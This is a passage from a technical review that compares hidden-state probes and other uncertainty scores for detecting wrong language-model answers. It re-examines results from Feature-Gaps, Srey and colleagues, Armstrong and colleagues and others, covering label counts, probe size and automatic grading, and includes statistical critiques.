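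The selected probe's cross-validated score is therefore too optimistic to report as the final result. Cawley and Talbot instead repeat the whole selection inside each round of an outer cross-validation, so that the answers in the outer test part do not influence the choice of direction or layer. Selecting the settings once on all the data made the error look lower on all 13 standard datasets they tested, although there were only two settings to choose. On a breast cancer dataset, the error was 26.3% with a single selection and 27.5% when they repeated the selection in each round. In another experiment, sharing settings between rounds most favoured the classifier whose selection was least reliable, so this shortcut can change which method appears best.

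The repetition takes little compute for linear probes, because the language model computes the hidden states only once. Even so, with 64 labels, choosing a slightly suboptimal layer in advance may well work better than picking the layer that appears best out of 32.

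## Experiments that compare the scores on familiar data

On real hidden states, a probe fitted on 256 labels averages an AUROC of about 0.72 on new answers, far above the 0.53 in the theoretical example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions. The correctness signal must therefore be stronger than in that example or lie in far fewer dimensions. The 0.72 average comes from testing each probe on new questions from the same dataset as its labelled answers, which is the easiest test because the topics, format and typical mistakes stay the same.

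### Feature-Gaps against eleven other scores

Bakman and colleagues tested Feature-Gaps on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The questions in Qasper are about scientific papers, those in HotpotQA about facts spread over several Wikipedia passages, and those in NarrativeQA about long stories. The models always received the text along with the question. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers using the text and human-written reference answers.

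Two of the eleven rival scores, SAPLMA and Lookback Lens, were fitted on the same 256 labelled examples as Feature-Gaps. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, trained here to predict whether the model's own answer is right. Lookback Lens is a classifier fitted on how the model divides its attention between the supplied text and the answer it has written so far. SAR did best on average among the rivals that don't use labels. It samples five answers and computes an entropy that gives more weight to the more relevant words and answers.

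The table gives PRR, with AUROC in brackets, both times 100:

| Model and dataset | Feature-Gaps | SAPLMA | SAR | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.9 (75.3) | 59.9 (74.7) | 53.9 (71.9) | 42.7 (67.2) | 47.7 (68.8) |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 66.6 (78.0) | 53.0 (72.8) | 53.5 (71.7) | 47.6 (69.0) | 50.8 (69.9) |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 59.7 (74.0) | 47.3 (67.5) | 59.7 (75.2) | 51.9 (72.3) | 57.9 (72.6) |
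| Mistral, Qasper | 59.7 (75.9) | 44.4 (69.1) | 54.9 (71.3) | 51.6 (69.6) | 51.2 (70.4) |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 54.2 (71.4) | 53.2 (73.3) | 36.0 (68.1) | 42.1 (68.9) | 28.8 (62.5) |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 38.5 (65.1) | 53.8 (71.3) | 51.0 (70.9) | 54.4 (75.1) | 43.0 (67.8) |
| Qwen, Qasper | 58.5 (73.3) | 59.1 (75.2) | 45.1 (67.4) | 41.4 (67.1) | 42.7 (66.9) |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 62.6 (76.1) | 57.9 (76.2) | 36.5 (65.6) | 35.8 (65.1) | 27.9 (58.6) |
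| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 51.0 (70.7) | 45.1 (68.8) | 48.5 (69.0) | 47.5 (69.5) | 42.3 (65.2) |
| Average | 57.3 (73.3) | 52.6 (72.1) | 48.8 (70.1) | 46.1 (69.3) | 43.6 (67.0) |

Feature-Gaps has the highest PRR in seven of the nine rows, counting a tie with SAR. Its lead over the best other method is by far the largest for Llama on HotpotQA, where it matches the improvement of "up to" 13 points reported in the abstract. The median lead is 2.5 points.

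Bakman and colleagues write that Feature-Gaps comes first or second in both measures everywhere except for Mistral on NarrativeQA. Their figures contain one more exception, for Mistral on HotpotQA, where Feature-Gaps has an AUROC of 71.4, behind SAPLMA (73.3) and the sampling method Kernel Language Entropy (71.9) and level with Lookback Lens. It is still first or second there in PRR, and in 15 of the 18 rankings overall.

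Feature-Gaps beats SAPLMA by an average of 4.7 points in PRR but only 1.2 in AUROC. One possible reason is that Feature-Gaps uses the labels to choose the layers with the highest PRR, which tunes it to that measure.

Bakman and colleagues report a single figure for each result, without error bars. If about a third of 1,000 test answers are wrong, an AUROC of 75 has a standard error of 1.8 points by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Assuming a correlation of 0.6, the difference between two scores tested on the same answers would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so gaps of up to about 3 points could easily be due to chance. Feature-Gaps beats SAPLMA by more than that in three rows, loses by more than that in one, and is within that margin in five. This estimate doesn't include the variation that comes from which 256 answers were labelled.

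How much the labels help depends on how well perplexity already works, which needs no labels and almost no extra computation. For Qwen on HotpotQA, Feature-Gaps reaches a PRR of 62.6, compared with 27.9 for perplexity. For Llama on NarrativeQA, it scores only 1.8 points higher than perplexity.

On HotpotQA, Lookback Lens came close to Feature-Gaps for Mistral, with a PRR of 52.2, and for Qwen, with 60.0, but was further behind for Llama, with 53.3. Bakman and colleagues could not run it on the other two datasets because storing all the attention weights for such long texts exceeded the memory of eight 40-gigabyte GPUs, at least with the standard software they used. Hidden states need far less memory because their number grows linearly with the length of the text, while the number of attention weights grows with its square.

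Two other competing methods check directly whether the text supports the answer. One prompts a language model, and the other uses a small model trained to do this. Their average PRRs were 21 and 37, both lower than perplexity's. This may be partly because a statement can agree with the text and still be the wrong answer to the question.

### Mistral and the long stories

Feature-Gaps ranks ninth of eleven in PRR for Mistral on NarrativeQA. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the model's context window, the longest text it can process, which is 32,000 tokens. They suggest that the feature activations become unreliable on longer texts, which make up 13.3% of the dataset.

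The overlong items can explain only part of the drop. Suppose that their scores were random, and that right and wrong answers were equally likely to be overlong. About 25% of right-wrong pairs would then include at least one overlong item, and these pairs would have an AUROC of 50. The remaining pairs would need an AUROC of about 70 to produce the observed 65.1 overall. That is still below the 71.3 that SAPLMA achieved with the overlong items included.

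SAPLMA and the difference in means also use Mistral's hidden states for the same texts, and the difference in means beat Feature-Gaps here by 10 points of PRR. So the hidden states did contain usable information about correctness, and the weakness of Feature-Gaps may lie in its PCA. PCA maximises a sum of squares, so a few extreme differences can determine the direction, and about 34 of the 256 labelled items would have been too long. Rerunning the method without those items would test this explanation. The problem may also begin below 32,000 tokens, since models often handle long texts badly before reaching their official limit, as Bakman and colleagues point out.

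### What each direction contributes

Bakman and colleagues also tested each of the three directions alone. Over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the PRRs were:

| Score | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 50.2 | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Context comprehension | 48.0 | 21.4 | 66.8 |
| Context reliance | 38.6 | −16.9 | 60.7 |
| All three combined | 57.3 | 38.5 | 66.6 |
| Best single direction, chosen in hindsight | 56.7 | 37.3 | 66.8 |

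The combination beats the best single direction in five of the nine cases. The difference ranges from a gain of 5.6 points (Qwen on Qasper) to a loss of 5.9 (Qwen on NarrativeQA), and averages 0.6. Bakman and colleagues argue that combining has a "regularizing" role, because the best direction changes from case to case and the combination evens this out.

The averages support combining the three directions. Nobody knows in advance which direction is best for a dataset, and always using honesty, the best of the three on average, scores 7 points lower than the combination. But one could also use the 256 labels to pick a single direction for each dataset. The paper does not test this simpler rule, which might come close to the 56.7 obtained by picking the best direction in hindsight. If it did, the three fitted weights would be almost unnecessary.

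The reason the best direction changes is less clear. Bakman and colleagues attribute the change to the randomness of using a small labelled set. If they are right, another 256 answers from the same dataset would often produce a different best direction. Another possible explanation is that different datasets need different features. Comprehension was the best direction on HotpotQA for two of the three models, which would make sense for questions that require combining several passages. Repeating the fit on several samples from each dataset would distinguish the two explanations.

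Context reliance had a PRR of −16.9 for Llama on NarrativeQA, so answers that looked more reliant on the text were more often wrong. This is strange because the method picked the layer where the activation ranked the labelled answers best. With 32 layers to choose from, it may have picked one that ranked those answers well by chance, or there may have been a sign error. The combination still reached 59.7, 3 points above honesty alone, presumably because the fitted weight shrank the misleading feature or reversed its sign.

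Three random directions, put through the same labelled steps, had a PRR as high as 34.5, for Llama on Qasper, where the plain entropy of sampled answers scored 29.1. For Qwen on HotpotQA, random directions reached only 4.3. A PRR of 30 from a new probe is therefore weak evidence that its directions represent what their names suggest, unless random directions score much lower under the same procedure.

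Subtracting the two runs in each contrast also helped some models more than others. Compared with applying PCA to the negative runs alone, such as "be a liar", it added an average of 5 points for Mistral, 12 for Llama and 34 for Qwen.

### Nineteen inputs to the same probe

Feature-Gaps and SAPLMA differ in their inputs, the size of the classifier and how they use the labels, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Srey and colleagues varied one choice at a time. They fed 19 kinds of features to the same linear probe, using seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Three datasets have questions with short factual answers, two have yes-or-no questions, and two have multiple-choice questions. The researchers used about 1,000 questions from each dataset, 80% to fit the probe and 20% to test it. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds.

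The table shows some of the 19. The sizes are for a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) per layer and 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

| Input to the linear probe | Numbers per answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 4,096 | 82.8 |
| Lookback ratios | 1,024 | 82.4 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens, plus average token probability | 2,049 | 82.0 |
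| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 4,096 | 81.9 |
| Hidden states of all layers, joined | over 130,000 | 80.9 |
| Ten highest token probabilities at each layer | 320 | 76.5 |
| Two measures of how layers differ, plus entropy | 3 | 75.6 |
| Distance from the hidden states of right answers | 33 | 64.8 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 1 | 58.3 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 52.8 |

The lookback ratio, which Lookback Lens uses, has one value per attention head. If a head gives an average attention of 0.02 to each token of the input and 0.06 to each earlier token of the answer, its ratio is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 0.25. Chuang and colleagues designed it in 2024 to detect answers that stray from a supplied text. It also worked in these experiments, where most of the questions came without a supplied text. A probe on the lookback ratios needs a quarter as many weights as a probe on a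 full hidden state.

The top four inputs are too close to separate. Among the 19 features, averaged hidden states had a mean rank of 3.7 (standard error 0.3) and lookback ratios had a mean rank of 4.1 (standard error 0.5). Each test set has only about 200 answers, so the AUROC for a single model and dataset can be off by several points. The gap between these four inputs and the lower-ranked compressed ones is much larger than that. For example, turning the hidden states into distances from the typical right answer loses most of the useful information.

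Joining all the layers gave a slightly lower AUROC than averaging them. The gap was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, where joined layers scored 53 and averaged layers 62. This measure puts more weight on whether the answers with the highest uncertainty scores are wrong. The probe on the joined layers probably overfitted, because it had over 130,000 weights and only about 800 labels to fit them.

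Of the inputs in this study, the one with only three numbers is the most similar to Feature-Gaps. The three numbers had AUROCs of 51.5, 52.9 and 58.3 separately and 75.6 together. Part of this gain may arise because a linear probe on a single number can only keep the order of the answers or reverse it, and Srey and colleagues found that the fitted sign for the two layer measures was unstable. Even so, the three numbers together scored only 7 points lower than 4,096 numbers. The three-number input also had the lowest calibration error, with an ECE of 15 compared with 23 for averaged hidden states.

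Perplexity did far worse here than in the Feature-Gaps experiments, where its average AUROC was 67.0. The answer format may be the reason. In four of the seven datasets, the model writes an answer such as "Answer: B", and it is almost certain of the first tokens whether or not the letter is right. Averaging over those tokens dilutes the probability of the letter, which is the only one that matters. Hidden-state probes lead perplexity by about 30 points in this study and by 5 in the Feature-Gaps experiments, although both measured the same kind of score. A large lead over perplexity on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor predictor of the lead on free-form answers.

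### Do larger probes help?

For one model, Qwen-3-8B, Srey and colleagues tried two larger probes in place of the linear one. The first was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which has about 131,000 weights if the input has 4,096 numbers. The second was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs. Both improved results for the weaker features, especially those with only a few numbers, but made little difference for hidden states and attention.

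This makes sense for a feature such as entropy. If answers with medium entropy were the most reliable, a small network could represent that pattern but a linear probe could not. The convolutional network is a less natural test for hidden states, because their neighbouring positions have no special relation.

Linear probes also did better in most comparisons on a related task. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), probes predict which misconception a question involves rather than whether an answer is right. The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. A two-layer network scored lower than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024, and never scored more than 0.012 higher.

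Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found the opposite. They sampled up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions and followed each answer with the word "True" or "False". The probe had to tell whether that word fitted the answer. With between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples, a network with three hidden layers clearly beat the best linear probe on new questions from the same dataset:

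| Model | Network, AUROC | Best linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2 | 63.2 |

The best linear probe was LDA, fitted on at least 280 examples per dimension. Regularizing its covariance estimate changed almost nothing, so a shortage of labels does not explain the gap.

The design of the task may explain some of it. Suppose the hidden state contains one number for whether the answer is right (1 or −1) and another for the added word (1 for "True", −1 for "False"). The word fits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair lies on opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate the two cases. A linear probe can succeed only if the hidden state also contains a number for whether the word fits, while a network can compute this from the first two numbers. Bhandari and colleagues had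 a good reason to choose this task, since features of the answer alone, such as its length, cannot predict the label. But it gives larger probes an advantage that they may not have when predicting correctness directly.

With a few hundred ordinary correctness labels, a linear probe is therefore a better default than a neural network. A million labels might justify a network, but hardly anyone has that many except for trivia questions, where software can grade sampled answers by matching them against a reference.

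### Whether the two studies conflict

Bakman and colleagues report that Feature-Gaps, which uses three chosen directions, beats a classifier fitted on whole hidden states. Srey and colleagues, who tested 19 features, report that almost nothing beats a linear probe on whole hidden states. Both results can be right, because Srey and colleagues did not test Feature-Gaps, and the eleven methods that Bakman and colleagues compared with it did not include a penalised or early-stopped linear probe.

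The studies also differ in whether their questions come with a text. All the questions in the Feature-Gaps experiments did, but only one of the seven datasets in the other study, BoolQ, supplies one. Two of the three Feature-Gaps directions would have little to measure on the other six datasets.

The different numbers of labels could also explain both results, even if the questions were identical. Fitting three weights instead of thousands should help less with about 800 labels than with 256, and the information that three directions leave out should matter more.

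The Feature-Gaps result is harder to interpret because the main baseline is SAPLMA, a network with several hidden layers. The architecture comparison by Srey and colleagues suggests that a linear probe on the same hidden states would do about as well as SAPLMA or better. Feature-Gaps leads SAPLMA by only 1.2 points of AUROC on average, so a slightly stronger baseline could erase the lead. Bakman and colleagues fitted only one linear baseline on correctness labels, the difference in means. Its average PRR was lower than SAPLMA's, but it is also the least flexible linear method. In the experiments of Bhandari and colleagues, where labels were plentiful, its validation AUROC for Gemma was 66, compared with 73 for logistic regression and 77 for LDA.

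A direct test would fit Feature-Gaps and a penalised linear probe on the same 256 answers to questions about supplied texts, and repeat this for several samples of that size. Until someone runs this test, the argument for using three directions rather than an ordinary linear probe on familiar data rests mainly on theory about small labelled sets.

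## Experiments that vary the number of labels

A probe restricted to three directions should have its largest advantage when labels are scarce. Most early work used many labels. Azaria and Mitchell had 6,084 labelled statements, and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor et al., 2024) used about a thousand graded answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use as few as 25 labels, and their estimates of how many are enough range from a few dozen to more than 500.

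### Feature-Gaps with fewer labels

Bakman and colleagues reran Feature-Gaps with 64 and 128 labelled examples. The table gives PRR times 100, alongside perplexity and SAR, which need no labels:

| Model and dataset | 64 labels | 128 labels | 256 labels | Perplexity | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 57.0 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
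| Llama, NarrativeQA | 57.5 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 38.3 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 49.5 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 36.0 |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 39.4 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen, Qasper | 41.1 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 27.9 | 36.5 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 37.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 42.3 | 48.5 |
| Average | 49.4 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 48.8 |

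Reducing the number of labels from 256 to 128 lowers the PRR of Feature-Gaps by 1.8 points on average, and reducing it to 64 lowers it by another 6.0. With 64 labels, Feature-Gaps has a lower PRR than perplexity in five of the nine rows, and for Mistral on Qasper it is 13 points lower. Its average is higher because it leads perplexity by about 20 points on HotpotQA, while perplexity leads by about 1 point on average on the other two datasets. These results don't support Bakman and colleagues' conclusion that Feature-Gaps with 64 labels is still "substantially stronger" than the alternatives.

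The claim holds up much better for 128 labels. There Feature-Gaps beats perplexity in eight of the nine rows and SAR in seven.

The benefit of more labels varies a lot between models. On Qasper, quadrupling the labels raised the PRR by half a point for Llama, 17 points for Qwen and 21 for Mistral. The models may really differ, or the 64 examples used for Mistral and Qwen may have happened to produce a bad choice of layer or a bad direction. The paper reports one figure per setting, with no repeated draws or error bars, so we can't tell which. The table does show some noise, since more labels lowered the PRR in 6 of the 18 steps, by up to 3.5 points, and on NarrativeQA all three models did slightly worse with 256 labels than with 128.

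The experiment also reduced the number of contrast pairs along with the number of labels, so the run with 64 labels had only 64 pairs. In Nadler's model of PCA, having a quarter as many pairs doubles the signal strength needed to find the direction even partially. Estimating the honesty and context-reliance directions from a larger set of unlabelled questions might well raise the figures in the first column, but Bakman and colleagues did not test this.

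SAPLMA, the neural network on hidden states, was tested only with 256 labels. Feature-Gaps with 128 labels has a higher average PRR than SAPLMA with 256 (55.5 against 52.6) and scores higher in seven of the nine rows. With 64 labels, Feature-Gaps has a lower average than SAPLMA and scores higher in four rows. A fair comparison would also train SAPLMA on the smaller sets.

*PARALLAX* (2026), a study of how benchmark construction can inflate the scores of error detectors, tests SAPLMA on other data with 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and all available labels, using 10 random seeds for each size. SAPLMA came close to its best AUROC at 250 labels. If the same is true of the Feature-Gaps datasets, SAPLMA was already near its best in the main comparison, and more labels would not have closed the gap. SAPLMA probably performs somewhat worse with fewer than 250 labels, but it is not known whether it loses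 more than Feature-Gaps does.

### When a probe overtakes scores that need no labels

Srey and colleagues varied the number of labels used to fit linear probes on Qwen-3-8B, with the seven short-answer datasets from their main experiments. Average AUROC reached what they call a useful threshold at around 128 to 256 labels. Adding more, up to the roughly 800 available, brought only modest gains. The probe on the last token's hidden state did well even with few labels, despite having about 4,000 weights to fit.

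The paper does not define "useful", and each point on these curves comes from a single random seed. Training the probes also requires validation answers to decide when to stop, and the paper does not specify whether the label counts include them. The range of 128 to 256 labels is therefore a rough guide for short answers.

Their experiment on longer texts gives a clearer picture. Qwen-3-8B wrote short biographies of 100 people, one language model split them into individual factual claims, and another marked each claim true or false. Srey and colleagues then fitted a linear probe on 64, 128 or 256 of these claims, again using the last token's hidden state. They tested it on biographies like those it was fitted on and on eight other sets of texts, most of them about subjects such as cities, books and films:

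| Labelled claims | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, other texts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.8 | 58.1 |
| 128 | 72.4 | 60.8 |
| 256 | 78.2 | 62.0 |

On the biographies, the entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 66.9 and semantic entropy had 71.9, neither of which needs labels. A probe fitted on 64 labels was slightly worse than next-token entropy, which takes almost no computation. With 128 labels the probe matched semantic entropy, and with 256 it was 6 points better.

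AUROC was also still rising at 256 labels, and the last doubling added 5.7 points. Each AUROC on the biographies has a standard error of about 2 points, and if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.6, their difference has a standard error of about 1.8. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of test claims. But the standard errors don't account for the choice of claims to label, and a different set of 64 could have given a noticeably different result.

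A biography contained about eight claims, so 256 claims correspond to roughly 31 biographies. Claims about the same person have a lot in common, so 256 of them are less informative than 256 answers to unrelated questions. This similarity could also make the probe look better than it is if some of the people appeared in both the labelled set and the test set.

Increasing the number of labels from 64 to 256 added 13.3 points on the biographies but only 3.8 on the other texts, so most of what the probe learned from the extra labels was specific to biographies. A small neural network generalized less well to the other texts than the linear probe. With 128 labels, the network scored 73.7 on the biographies, about the same as the linear probe, but only 57.2 on the other texts.

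For the other two models, Srey and colleagues report results only with 256 labels. The number needed to beat a simple score evidently depends on the model. These are AUROCs on biographies:

| Score | Labels | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 256 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 66.1 |
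| Probe on lookback ratios | 256 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| Probe on three numbers | 256 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 77.4 |

With 256 labels, the hidden-state probe for Llama scored 9.5 points lower than plain entropy. Only the probe on three numbers, one of which is the entropy, did about as well as entropy alone. An imbalance between right and wrong claims can't explain the gap, because 58% of Llama's claims were right, a more even split than Qwen's 33%. Either Llama's last hidden state contains less information about these errors, or the probe would need many more labels to extract it. Plotting the probe's score against the number of labels for Llama would show which.

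### Whether fifty questions are enough

Armstrong and colleagues report that their probe direction, which points from wrong to right answers, stops improving after about 50 labelled questions.

The comparison of 50 and 100 questions comes from an earlier version of the paper, titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, which covers five models. That version argued that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and its abstract covers 12 models. The new title largely reverses the earlier version's main conclusion, and the comparison needs to be checked separately.

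It covers three models on ARC-Challenge, the four-option science test, with 500 test questions:

| Model | Accuracy, 50 questions | Accuracy, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The Llama row comes from layer 12, whose figures already looked unreliable. A second contradiction at that layer involves the right-minus-no-answer direction fitted on 50 questions. Its accuracy is 28.0% on 200 test questions in one table and 58.0% on 500 in another. Chance cannot explain a difference of 30 points, so this row is best ignored.

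Of the two remaining models, one shows no change and the other a drop of 2.2 points. An accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results are compatible with either a small gain or a small loss from doubling the labels.

Armstrong and colleagues also write that 50 questions did as well as or better than 100 in seven of nine comparisons, but their table shows this in only six. Two-thirds of the nine comparisons use the right-minus-no-answer direction, which does little better than guessing, so they provide almost no evidence about how many labels a useful direction needs.

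They also argue that the average difference has already settled with 50 questions, because its signal-to-noise ratio was 8.4 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. But noise alone gives a ratio of at least about $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the number of questions and $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state. Here $d$ is 1,536, which gives a ratio of about 5.5, so a good part of the 8.4 is noise.

The squares add up, which makes it possible to estimate the rest:

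$$8.4^2 - 5.5^2 \approx 40, \qquad \frac{40}{8.4^2} \approx 0.56.$$

With 50 questions, about 56% of the squared length of the average difference is signal, so the fitted direction is about 41 degrees from the one that unlimited questions would give. With 100 questions, the noise floor falls to 3.9 and the reported ratio is again 8.4, so the same calculation gives an angle of about 28 degrees. The direction was therefore still improving between 50 and 100 questions. This might raise accuracy by a few points, which a test of 500 questions could miss.

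For most of Armstrong and colleagues' directions, the ratio also fell slightly when the number of questions doubled. The noise floor could explain this, because the average contains less noise as questions are added, so the ratio should fall. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that larger sets contain more borderline questions.

Their results show that fewer than 50 questions can be too few. For high-school biology questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they fitted one direction on MMLU's own validation set, which typically has between 10 and 30 questions per subject, and another on 50 ARC-Challenge questions.

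| Model | Probability baseline | Direction from biology questions | Direction from 50 ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 35.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.0% | 48.7% | 60.7% |

For two of the three models, the direction from the biology questions was no better than the model's own probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the MMLU validation questions, some of which are borderline. The small number of questions would explain the result equally well. If that is the cause, accuracy still rises steeply somewhere between 10 and 50 questions.

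Fifty questions can be enough for a useful signal. On 1,999 pairs of a question and an answer option, Qwen's direction separated right from wrong options with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities. There is only weak evidence that more questions would add nothing.

### Why the numbers differ

The studies disagree partly because they count examples differently. Each of the 50 questions in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments has one right option and usually three wrong ones, so the directions are based on about 200 labelled answers. These also allow right and wrong answers to the same question to be compared. Someone who grades 50 of a model's own answers gets 50 labels and no such comparisons.

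*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) counts labels per class. It describes a detector for hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The test asks whether a given object is in a picture. The detector uses labelled tokens both to estimate how the model's attention normally behaves and to fit a linear probe:

| Labelled tokens per class | AUROC | Standard deviation |
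|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.936 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| 200 | 0.944 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.956 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.020 |
| About 2,400 (all) | 0.969 | 0.019 |

These are averages over three random seeds and three versions of the test, so the standard deviations include differences in difficulty between the versions. The average rises at every step, but the first 100 labels (50 per class) already give an AUROC within 0.033 of the final one. Such a high starting point suggests that the two kinds of token are easy to tell apart on this task, in which case even a poorly estimated direction ranks most answers correctly. On the biographies, by contrast, 64 labels give an AUROC of only 0.65.

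*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model on hidden states, fitted on a few dozen labelled samples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear model estimates the statistic and produces no uncertainty score, so the result doesn't show how many labels a correctness probe needs. Its labels are also numbers, which contain more information than the right-or-wrong labels used for correctness probes.

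The share of wrong answers also matters, because the rarer class limits how well a probe can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. A count of 50 examples per class doesn't show how many answers the researchers had to label to find them. In Srey and colleagues' experiment, 95% of Gemma-3-12B's claims about books were right, and finding 50 wrong ones would have taken about 1,100 labels.

A random sample of 256 claims would be worth very different amounts in different parts of that experiment. The last column uses the formula for unequal classes from the theory of the difference in means:

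| Texts | Share of claims that were right | Wrong claims among 256 | Equivalent number of evenly split labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 33% | 171 | 227 |
| Qwen, books | 89% | 28 | 101 |
| Gemma, books | 95% | 12 | 44 |

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so fitting an equally good probe takes more labels. People could avoid this by using a simple score, such as perplexity, to choose answers that are more likely to be wrong and labelling those. That would change the mix of answers the probe learns from, so it would need testing.

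Probes with fewer fitted weights seem to need fewer labels. Feature-Gaps, which fits three weights, gained about 8 points of PRR between 64 and 256 labels, which corresponds to roughly 4 points of AUROC on its datasets. The hidden-state probe on Qwen's biographies gained 13 points of AUROC over the same range. A smaller gain is what one would expect from a method with so few weights, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ.

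However, compressing the inputs does not always make a detector work with few labels. *PARALLAX* also tested LT-SVD, a detector that uses a sparse representation built with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. LT-SVD was not reliably better than chance with fewer than 500 labels, while SAPLMA, a neural network with far more weights than a linear probe, was near its best with 250. According to *PARALLAX*, LT-SVD did poorly with few labels because its sparse representation needs more data to become stable. Using fewer inputs helps only if they contain the information about correctness and change little from one labelled sample to the next.

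Finally, the studies have different standards for how many labels are enough. *PARALLAX* and Armstrong and colleagues look for the point where the curve flattens, while someone deciding whether to pay for labels needs to know when the probe overtakes a score that needs no labels. For Mistral on NarrativeQA, the Feature-Gaps curve is flat from 64 labels onwards at a PRR of about 39, so the probe stays below perplexity, which scores 43. On Qwen's biographies, by contrast, the probe overtook entropy somewhere between 64 and 128 labels, long before its curve flattened.

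Sixty-four labels are also too few to tell which of these cases applies to a new task. If a third of the answers are wrong, an AUROC measured on 64 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. That is larger than the gap between the probe and entropy on Qwen's biographies, even when the probe is fitted on 128 labels.

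## How the labels are made and how scores become probabilities

All these label counts assume that the labels are correct, but people and automatic graders both make mistakes.

For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a few lines of code can label the model's answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Free-form answers need a grader that recognises a correct answer worded differently from the reference. Writing new questions can cost far more than grading answers. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) put the cost of GPQA, a set of several hundred graduate-level science questions, at about $120,000 in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*.

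### Word overlap, alignment models and judges

Srey and colleagues compared three automatic graders on short answers by Qwen-3-8B. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. AlignScore is a model trained to measure whether two texts agree factually. The third was a language-model judge, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Srey and colleagues turned the ROUGE and AlignScore scores into labels with a threshold of 0.5.

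Word overlap easily mislabels short answers. If the reference answer is "Nantes", only one of the six words in the reply "The museum is now in Nantes" matches it. The reply's ROUGE-1 score, which usually combines precision and recall for single words, is 0.29, so a right answer gets the label "wrong". If the reference is "Nantes in France", the wrong answer "Lyon in France" scores 0.67 and gets the label "right".

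A person also graded 100 answers from each dataset. The table shows how often each grader agreed with that person, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Grader | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 85% (0.68) | 56% (0.24) | 95% (0.76) |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of adjacent words) | 66% (0.25) | 32% (0.07) | 89% (0.32) |
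| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
| Language-model judge | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

The judge did best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on SciQ, a set of science questions. ROUGE-2 does badly partly because a one-word reference contains no word pairs, so no answer can match it. It reaches 89% on PopQA, but its kappa of 0.32 implies that chance alone would give about 84%. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, so most answers are wrong, and a grader that marks nearly every answer incorrect will usually be right.

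Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. Srey and colleagues also used the judge's labels for testing, which favours a probe that has learned the judge's mistakes. The judge and a person disagreed only 2 to 6% of the time, so this advantage should be small.

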